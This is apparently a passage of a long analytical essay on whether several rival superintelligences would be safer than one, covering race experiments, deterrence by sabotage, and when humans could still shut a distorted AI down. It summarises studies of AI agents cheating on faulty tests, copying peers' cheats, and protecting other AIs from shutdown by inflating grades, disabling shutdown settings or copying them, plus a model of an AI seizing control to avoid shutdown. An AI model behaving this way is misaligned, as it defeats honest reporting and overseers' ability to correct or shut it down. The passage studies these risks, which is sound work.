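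There is also a little experimental evidence from humans. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

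The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect was weaker. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have behaved without one. The players also risked only their own setbacks, while a real AI disaster could harm everyone.

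None of this work measures the chance of a distorted goal. The disasters in these models could include AIs that kill everyone, and careless work might produce more of those and fewer near misses. In the earlier toy model, research of quality $a$ gives a near miss with probability $a(1-a)$. This probability is about 0.2 for a careful project with $a$ at 0.72. It rises to 0.25 if racing lowers $a$ to 0.5, but falls to 0.16 if racing lowers $a$ to 0.2. A very reckless race could therefore make $p_n$ smaller than $p_1$, because most of the failed AIs would not care about people at all.

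### How moral views change the answer

That last result would be an improvement only for someone who cared about suffering and nothing else. Such a person could apply the comparison unchanged. They would be indifferent between one AI and five in the first illustration, and would choose several powers in the second if $K$ were below 4.25.

Other people most fear a total loss, in which everyone lives under distorted rule. They have a strong reason to prefer five independent AIs to a singleton with a 20% chance of distortion. Even if racing raises each AI's chance of distortion to 25%, the chance that all five go wrong is only about 0.1%. If avoiding total loss were all that mattered, five AIs would be the better choice until each had a 72% chance of distortion. But on average, 72% of people would then live under distorted rule, which seems far too many. Part of the appeal of keeping one decent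 society is that it might later rescue the others, and $c$ already includes that possibility.

Someone who found even one distorted territory intolerable would choose the singleton, because it has an 80% chance of producing none, compared with 33% for five AIs.

Counting flourishing as well as suffering complicates the second illustration. Let $G$ be the value of a world in which everyone flourishes, in the same units as $D$. The singleton is then worth $0.8G - 20$. If the people whom other powers save from suffering never go on to flourish, several powers are worth $0.75G - 15.75 - K$. They are better only if

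$$K < 4.25 - 0.05G.$$

With $G$ at 50, several powers are better only if $K$ is below 1.75, and with $G$ above 85 the singleton is better even without conflict. But if everyone saved from suffering goes on to flourish, the flourishing share under several powers rises from 75% to about 84%. Several powers are then better if $K < 4.25 + 0.0425G$, which is about 6.4 with $G$ at 50. Someone who values flourishing therefore needs to know both how many people the other powers could rescue from a contentment maximiser and whether those people could recover. $K$ would also have to include any flourishing that conflict destroyed.

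### The general case for several powers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that people favour scenarios with one dominant AI project partly because they seem safer, while neglecting the dangers. It warns that a single authority could lock in its values or stagnate, that the prize of ultimate power would attract ruthless people, and that one accident or successful attack could bring down the whole system.

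The post also lists dangers of dividing power. Many groups might get the means to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks, and any of the AIs might try to take over. The powers might also fail to coordinate even when cooperation would benefit them all. The post concludes that several powers "might very well turn out to be the lesser evil" and that the option deserves more study.

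The post argues that $p_n$ could be lower than $p_1$. It suggests that a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool a single organisation than an ecosystem of many, which would put more effort into red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). This seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that splitting a fixed pool of resources leaves less for safety. Both could be true if firms neglected flaws in their own AIs but worked hard to expose flaws in their rivals'. However, they would need enough access to their rivals' AIs to find those flaws, and racing firms have reasons to deny each other that access.

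The comparison above has no term for conflict on the singleton's side. But if one project seemed about to take over the world, its rivals might attack before it could, and that war would cause suffering too. If the expected suffering from such a war were 3 units, several powers would be better in the second illustration as long as $K$ was below 7.25.

The post's appeal to history is weaker. It associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, and describes institutions with several centres of power as more resilient. But the regimes it refers to all existed alongside other countries, so they are better evidence about how states should divide power internally than about how many powers the world should have.

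It also proposes ways to make a world of several powers safer. For instance, AI agents that could read each other's code might make agreements that humans can't, because each could check in advance that the other would keep its word. If this worked between superintelligences, it could lower $K$ considerably, but the post offers it as an idea to develop and doesn't test it on systems that capable.

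A reader's comment on the post makes a point similar to the calculation at the start of this section. Leaving racing aside, having more frontier AIs raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is badly aligned. With five AIs that each have a 20% chance of distortion, those chances are 99.97% and 67%. The reader adds that humans who could not defeat a superintelligence alone might still decide a conflict between two of them. If so, one good AI among five could be worth much more to the victims than the fifth of the world it ruled.

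## Could rival AIs stop a superintelligence with distorted goals?

A sound AI, meaning one that cares properly about people, could help a distorted AI's victims only by stopping or limiting what that AI did. The distorted AI's rivals would have to notice that something was wrong, be close enough in capability to intervene, and have a reason to act. They would also have to act together, unless one of them was strong enough to succeed alone. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. The 70% is invented, but rescue can be unlikely even if each condition is likely to hold.

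### Would rivals notice?

A mass killing would be hard to hide from a neighbouring superintelligence, but the contentment maximiser's territory might look peaceful from a distance, full of well-fed people with readings above 80. The AI would also have good reason to conceal anything that might provoke an attack. To learn how the people there were being treated, a rival would need inspectors, refugees or some way of examining the implants.

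The rival would also have to recognise that what it saw was harmful. If it judged welfare by the same sensor, it would conclude from the readings that its neighbour was doing well. Even perfect surveillance would not help, because the rival's own goal would contain the same mistake.

Current AI systems can spot each other's misconduct in easy cases. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, language models that use tools to act on their own. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer could see all the code and had a clear rule to apply. An AI with distorted goals would not hand over its code, and its rivals would have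 no agreed rule about when an implant does more harm than good.

### Would they be close enough in capability?

No developer has kept a long lead in recent years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test scores into an index of model capability, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's 2026 count of lead changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months. The count is by model, so some of the changes may be a company's newer model overtaking its older one.

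Weaker competitors are also only months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's figure, open models would be nearly eight months behind.

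Whether a few months is close enough depends on how quickly an AI could attack. In their draft paper on polarity, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. $LT$ is how far the second AI lags behind the first, $AT$ is how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second, and $DT$ is how long the second needs to prepare a defence. If the first AI attacks and the second tries to defend itself, the first ends up ruling alone when

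$$AT < LT + DT.$$

For example, suppose the second AI is four months behind the first and needs one month to prepare. The first then has five months to attack, which is enough if it needs three months but not if it needs six. Epoch's gaps are only a rough guide to $LT$, because test scores may not measure the ability to disable a rival.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would really take, and the model's result depends heavily on these times. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defence 3, and a single ruler is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15 and an attack 30, and the chance of a single ruler is about 0.3%. They lean towards short attack times, partly because of research on cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one weakness in the defender's software,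 they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender gains the advantage only when it can find and fix nearly all the weaknesses.

A fast feedback loop in AI research could let the leading AI pull far ahead of its rivals, which are now close behind. If AIs did most of the research that improves them, each improvement would speed up the next, and the leader would benefit first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The first nine months bring it to a crossover point, after which the AI itself drives most of the progress, and the rest takes three months. A project with a six-month lead would then have a strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. Bostrom says this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead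 large enough to dominate all others even if they united against it.

The same lead in months gives the first AI a larger advantage when capability grows faster. A four-month lead would make it 1.26 times as capable as the second AI if capability doubled every year, and 16 times as capable if capability doubled every month.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, by contrast, the answer depends only on the three times, so a spurt of progress that left them unchanged would make no difference. They leave open whether relative capability should count too. It probably should, since an AI 16 times as capable as its rival could presumably attack faster and break through better defences. Epoch's counts are weak evidence about such a period, because they come mostly from years in which humans led the research. They also leave out any lead that a developer keeps secret by using its best AI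 only for its own work.

Strong defences could also make it harder to help the victims. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to many AIs, they assume that a completed defence blocks attacks from every source. Such a defence would protect a sound AI from a distorted neighbour, but it would also protect the distorted AI from anyone trying to rescue the people under its control. The planet could end up divided among several AIs with almost no power to intervene in each other's territories.

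Rescuers would then have to strike before the distorted AI finished its defences, or put pressure on it from outside. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that AIs might refuse to trade with one that had attacked and failed, which would harm the attacker if each AI was better at making some goods than others. Rivals could use the same sanction against an AI that mistreated people. A contentment maximiser that imported the parts for its implants might make concessions, but it might also cut whatever its people could lose without their readings falling below 80.

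### Would they have a reason to act?

A rival that is indifferent to people will fight over resources but not over how people are treated. Suppose a paperclip maximiser shares a border with the contentment maximiser and wants the iron under the other's cities. It might start a war for the iron, but it would accept a deal that gave it the mines and left the people in their sealed rooms. If it conquered the whole territory, it would kill the people, which would end any suffering without saving them.

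Another distorted AI might maximise the number of people who tell it they are grateful. It would then have a strong reason to capture the contentment maximiser's subjects, and it might remove their implants, but only to make them express gratitude.

Even a sound AI might not fight the distorted one. An AI that faithfully served one country might have no reason to risk a war for foreigners. An AI that cared equally about everyone would still have to consider what would happen if it lost. Suppose it and the distorted AI each rule a fifth of the world's population, and the winner of a war takes over the loser's people. The sound AI would then stand to gain as many people as it risked losing, so it should attack only if its chance of victory was above 50%. It would need even better odds to make up for the harm of the war itself.

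Fear could give any AI a reason to attack, whatever it thought of people. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward $r$ at each step until humans shut it down, which they do with probability $p$ per step. At a one-off cost $C$, it can seize control, after which nobody can stop it. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which measures how much it values later rewards, its gain from seizing control at once is

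$$\Delta = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The second term is the value of the rewards the AI can then collect forever, and the third is the value of continuing under the threat of shutdown. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $p$ at 1%, the gain is about $48.7r - C$, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk.

The same formula applies if the AI might be shut down by rival AIs rather than humans. The more likely they are to shut it down, the more it gains by disabling them first. But Saklakov assumes that seizing control always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability $q$ and that failure destroys the AI. The gain is then about $99qr - 50.25r - C$, which is negative for any $q$ below about 51%, even if $C$ is zero. With these numbers, rivals can deter an attack if they have at least an even chance of defeating it. A rival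 that poses some danger to the AI but couldn't survive an attack would be in the worst position.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about what current AIs do when another AI misbehaves. The researchers put 1,260 agents in teams of three, with each team running one of seven models. Each agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass them all. To add pressure, the instructions told the agent that its three previous attempts had failed. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code.

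Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the cheat in 87% to 97% of their final reports, depending on the model and on whether a human auditor was supposed to be reading the chat. Agents running the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. Expecting an auditor made little difference overall: agents reported the cheat 31% of the time with an auditor and 29% without one. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message that contained the confession, so we can't tell whether they would have reported a cheat they knew about.

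The agents could easily expose the cheat, since they were already writing a report to a user. A superintelligence would have no higher authority to report a rival to, so it would have to confront the rival directly. Very few agents confronted the cheat directly. Two Claude Opus agents replied to it in the chat and urged it to tell its own user.

Some models protect other AIs from shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication study, tested this by asking a model to grade another AI's work or to manage the server where that AI was stored. An honest grade or a routine clean-up would have led to the other AI's shutdown. Some models inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown setting or copied the other AI to a different server. They did so more often when a record showed that the two had worked well together. The study ran each combination of model, task and record 50 times. In most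 scenarios, the effect was in the same direction as in the original study, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, differed by more than 20 percentage points.

When the researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, they found no significant difference across the four models they tested. The results therefore don't show a special loyalty among machines, which would make AIs less likely to police each other. A distorted AI might gain more protection from a long record of peaceful trade with its neighbours than from being an AI. The researchers also followed one small model through three stages of training. The total rate of protective behaviour hardly changed, although the model copied the other AI less often and more often behaved differently when monitored. If that held for larger models, developers could not rely on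 ordinary training to remove the behaviour.

### How many sound AIs would it take?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several AIs are probably safer than one, because humanity might not need most of them to be on its side. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of a safe outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. That may be enough if a critical mass of aligned AIs can protect people.

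They also suggest that humans could be useful partners in a coalition, as small states sometimes are in international politics. This works only if the AIs are closely matched. If two AIs have strengths of 50 and 48, humans who add 3 to the weaker side can decide the outcome. If a feedback loop then raises the stronger AI to 500, human help no longer matters.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list some added dangers too. The AIs might fight long, futile wars with humans as civilian casualties, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if lasting conflict, extreme suffering or other threats are likely enough, it may be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They also see drawbacks in two ways of making a multipolar outcome more likely. More AI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable them. If the AIs were more varied, one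 alignment method might no longer work for all of them.

The size of the critical mass matters enormously. Suppose there are five AIs, and each is sound with an independent probability of 0.6. The chance that at least three are sound is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If one sound AI can protect everyone, people are in danger only if all five are bad, so the chance of safety is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 0.99. If one bad AI can ruin everything, all five must be sound, so the chance of safety is $0.6^5$, or about 0.08. With a singleton, the chance would be 0.6, so five AIs could be much safer or much more dangerous than one.

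If a coalition needs a majority of sound AIs to succeed, it improves on a singleton only if each AI is more likely than not to be sound. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment puts that chance at 10%. Five AIs would then have about a 0.9% chance of including a sound majority, compared with a 10% chance that a single AI is sound. The chance that at least one of the five is sound is 41%. The thought experiment therefore supports a multipolar world only if a small minority of sound AIs can withstand the rest.

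A single sound AI could probably protect everyone only if it had a very large lead, which would make it close to a singleton itself. If defence is easy, each sound AI would more likely protect only its own people. On average, 60% of people would then be safe, the same average as under a singleton.

If attack is easy, one AI with distorted goals might well cause disaster. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a whole group, because the others would have to arm themselves or strike first. The conjecture is unproven, and the paper's formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model suggests that having many rivals gives some protection against conquest, because an attacker has to divide its resources among them and beat each one before that rival finishes its defences. If the AIs also don't know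 who is ahead, each has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

Even if most AIs had sound goals, they would still have to act together. Each might prefer that the others take the losses in a war, though AIs that all cared about the victims would have less reason to hold back than human states often do. The AIs with distorted goals might also unite, since a contentment maximiser and a paperclip maximiser would both have reason to fear the coalition. Current AIs can combine for harmful purposes. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

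### What if the AIs go wrong together?

The odds for five AIs depend on the assumption that each is sound or unsound independently of the others, which is unlikely. AIs built in similar ways tend to go wrong together, a problem known as correlated failure. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to reward good answers. If they all rely on hurried labellers, for example, their AIs may all learn to please hurried labellers. A developer may also train its model on the output of a competitor's model and so copy some of that model's faults. If every developer used contentment readings as its measure of welfare, all five AIs might become contentment maximisers, and none would see anything wrong with the others.

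We can add this to the earlier calculation. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ all five AIs share the same fate, sound with probability 0.6, and that otherwise they go wrong independently. A chance of safety that was $x$ under independence then becomes

$$0.6\rho + (1-\rho)x.$$

| What it takes to keep everyone safe | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
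| One sound AI | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| A sound majority | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Five sound AIs | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If distorted goals are completely correlated across AIs, five AIs are exactly as safe as one. Correlation makes people less safe if one sound AI is enough to protect them, but safer if one bad AI is enough to cause a disaster.

Ozer and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how correlated failures can be. When the fourth team member stayed silent, the two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. Five copies of any one of these models would have been little better than a single AI as a check on this kind of failure. Using models from different developers would have helped less than one might hope, because models from five of the six developers cheated in at least 78% of runs. The tasks were impossible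 and the models were deliberately put under pressure, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of failure, let alone to distorted goals.

AIs that start out different can also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Other agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost all of the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

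Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Peers had less influence in Ozer and colleagues' experiment. A teammate's confession raised the overall cheating rate from 63% to 66%, and a message from an honest teammate lowered it to 56%. Most models hardly reacted, and many GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agents had cheated before the teammate posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted strongly. Its cheating rate was 78% when the teammate was silent, 98% after a confession and 45% after an honest message. Some agents that cheated after the confession described cheating as the team's norm, although only one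 teammate had admitted to it.

A few honest agents can prevent much of the cheating if they warn the others early. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In another, 82% of agents ignored a warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so even the models' ranking may depend on the test.

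Copying a trick in a piece of code is very different from adopting a neighbour's goals. A mature superintelligence would probably protect its goals from its neighbours' influence, much as the contentment maximiser would refuse an update from its makers. The danger seems greater earlier, while developers are still choosing their AIs' goals. If one AI's territory seemed rich and contented, other developers might copy its design before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

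Greater variety among AIs would reduce the correlation between their failures, but it might also make each one less likely to be sound. Suppose five AIs of the same design would either all be sound, with a probability of 0.6, or all be unsound. Five AIs of different designs would each have a 0.5 chance of being sound, independently of the others. If one sound AI could protect everyone, variety would raise the chance of safety from 0.60 to 0.97. If safety needed a sound majority, variety would lower it to 0.50, and if one bad AI could ruin everything, to 0.03.

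Variety in methods may also make it harder for rivals to keep up. A developer can stay close to the leader by copying its methods, but its AI is then more likely to share the distorted goals of the leader's AI. A developer that works out its own methods has a better chance of building an AI that would recognise the distortion, but that AI may arrive too late to act.

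## Could human states stop it, and until when?

Rival superintelligences might arrive too late to stop a distorted one, but human states already exist, and the strongest could use spies, hackers and missiles against an AI project before anyone finished it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for doing so, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

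### How deterrence by sabotage would work

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why states would want to do this. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even make their nuclear deterrents useless. An American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. States would also fear that a rival might lose control of its AI. This second fear is more relevant to distorted goals, since an AI's makers could build a contentment maximiser even if they wanted no power over anyone.

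A state would first have to detect the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology, and security at most AI companies is too lax to keep their information from well-resourced states. The state would then have to decide when to act. Their main threshold for acting is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously, designing their own successors. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point.

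Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists means of sabotage from mild to extreme: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to cables and grid connections, assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centres and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, out of reach of missiles. A state would start with the mild measures. Each step would show the rival how serious the state was and give the rival a chance to back down. States would also tell each other in advance, at least roughly, what kinds of project they would attack.

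Attribution matters less than it does in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, but under MAIM states sabotage a project pre-emptively. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start its project, even if it would never learn who was responsible. But Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim might retaliate against the wrong state, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications.

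### Would the threat be enough?

Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had crossed the threshold. A project can approach automated research in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* question whether great powers could follow each other's progress that closely.

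Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a threat needn't be precise, but a vague threat doesn't help a state that can't see what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

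Sabotage might also achieve too little. The MIRI essay notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Suppose saboteurs destroyed the same share of an AI project's chips, the project couldn't replace them, and its speed depended only on how many were left. A project with twelve months to go would need about 13.5 months. To delay it by six months, saboteurs would have to destroy a third of the chips. In the essay's war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even military strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small.

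A delay may not deter a determined government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. It may therefore be tempted to carry on and hope the sabotage fails. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would bring them closer to general war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

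Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think deterrence would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, and its refusal to allow inspections would make its intentions clearer. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

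Delaney gives rough estimates for a case in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and a six-month delay would help the future victims of an AI with a distorted goal only if somebody used the time to find and correct that goal.

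### Could states agree not to race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept the assumptions of those who favor racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. Rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals could steal the research and keep up if their spies got in, and would have more reason to use force if they didn't.

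A state that avoided war could still lose control of its own AI. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its makers' army too, and a lead that large would probably require progress so fast that it left little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the makers did manage to control it, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory in the race would probably endanger the democracy it was meant to protect.

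They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$. It should hold back too if

$$10q > 2q + (1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

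With these payoffs, an agreement can survive a lot of suspicion, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification would not have to be close to perfect. But the result is sensitive to the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. If racing alone were still worth 2 but holding back alone scored −10, the required confidence would be about 58%.

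The argument should persuade a government that expects winning to be nearly as bad for it as losing. It is less likely to persuade one that trusts its engineers and believes its AI has the right goal. The makers of a contentment maximiser might believe that, and so greatly overestimate what they would gain by winning.

For verification, Katzke and Futerman suggest satellite observation of large data centres, backed up by whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They draw on research finding that arms control works best when a technology's military use is easy to tell from its civilian use and the technology is not integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions until it was finished. After that, inspectors would have to search systems that a whole country used every day.

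*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also recommends restraint. It warns of three risks in racing: a rival might overtake the country that races, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. Two countries might each expect to win a war because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its weapons. A race might also encourage states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. In the paper's view, China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States should improve safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

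The MIRI essay would keep deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. This would delay some benefits of AI, but inspectors can count chips, while nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI's goals reliably. The earlier threshold looks more promising against distorted goals than one that projects reach only when AIs are already designing their successors.

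Researchers at the RAND Corporation instead propose making the AI industry more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) seek resilience so that rivals have less to gain from attacking the industry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These measures might well prevent a war, but an AI industry that could survive foreign attacks would also be harder for other states to stop if one of its AIs turned out to have a distorted goal.

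### An AI that looks benevolent

All of these proposals measure power, such as the number of chips or the autonomy of AI research, so they would stop a distorted superintelligence mainly by stopping superintelligence in general. Delaney envisions MAIM succeeding through a long joint slowdown that gives researchers more time to work on alignment. That would help, but if both countries then judged welfare by the same contentment sensor, they could still build a contentment maximiser together.

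Such an AI might never make a bid for dominance that spies could recognise. It could begin by running one country's health service. Patients with chronic pain would sleep through the night, contentment readings would rise, and other governments would ask to use it too. It could then move from treating people who are ill to fitting everyone with an implant, in steps too small for any one of them to provoke resistance.

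The AI would also gain supporters, many of them sincere. Patients would fear losing their treatment, and ministers would be proud of the readings. Suppose the AI serves 40% of voters well, harms 20% and leaves the rest unaffected. If people vote in their own interest and the unaffected split evenly, 60% will vote to keep it. If most of the people it harms live abroad or can't vote, the majority will be larger.

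The people who run the AI might be its most dangerous supporters. If Katzke and Futerman are right, these people would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and the AI could give them what they wanted for as long as it needed their protection. A foreign power would also find it harder to justify sabotaging a system that runs a country's hospitals than a secret weapons project, because the sabotage would look like an attack on the patients.

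Factions could also work against the AI. The people it harmed would have reason to pass information to foreign governments, and companies that lost business to it might pay for investigations. No experiments support any of this, and whether factions helped or hindered the AI overall would depend on how quickly the harm became visible and who suffered it.

### When would human action stop working?

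Humans have the most control before deployment. The AI runs in a few known data centres, its makers can switch it off, and nobody depends on it yet. A government can halt a project on its own territory without a war. But humans also have the least evidence at this stage that anything is wrong, because the AI has had little chance to act on its goal.

This stage could end without a public launch. If AIs took over research inside a company, they might outgrow human control while outsiders were still using an older model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months to years, but they report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Katzke and Futerman argue that any attack would have to come before the superintelligence existed, because if rivals could still deter its owner afterwards, it would not have given the owner a decisive advantage.

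After an AI is widely deployed, the evidence about its goals improves, but shutting it down does more harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this harm keeps growing as people become more dependent on AI. Suppose a government puts the harm from leaving a distorted AI running at 100 units, and the harm from shutting it down at 1 unit in the first year, doubling every year. In the first year, a 1% chance that the AI's goal is distorted is enough to justify a shutdown. By the seventh year, the government needs to be 64% sure. In the eighth, a shutdown would do 128 units of harm, so the government would keep the AI running even if it were certain the goal was distorted. A government that gave proper weight to permanent suffering would put the harm from leaving the AI running much higher, but one that counted only its own citizens might not.

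Copies make a shutdown harder too. If ten countries ran the AI and each had an independent 80% chance of switching it off, the chance that all ten did so would be about 11%.

States would have some leverage while the AI depended on human industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, because the supply chains are fragile. Without replacement chips, a widely deployed AI would slowly lose computing power. Once it had its own power stations, mines and chip factories, and robots to maintain them, an embargo would achieve nothing. Its human supporters would also lose their influence, because it would no longer need them.

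Force might still work for a while. Delaney says that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough electronics to set AI development back by years. The triple-risk paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But an AI that built its own machines could shield them from the explosions. The explosions would also cut off electricity to the people the attackers wanted to help, so a state that waited until this stage might be unable to stop the AI without killing many of them.

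### What states had done by October 2026

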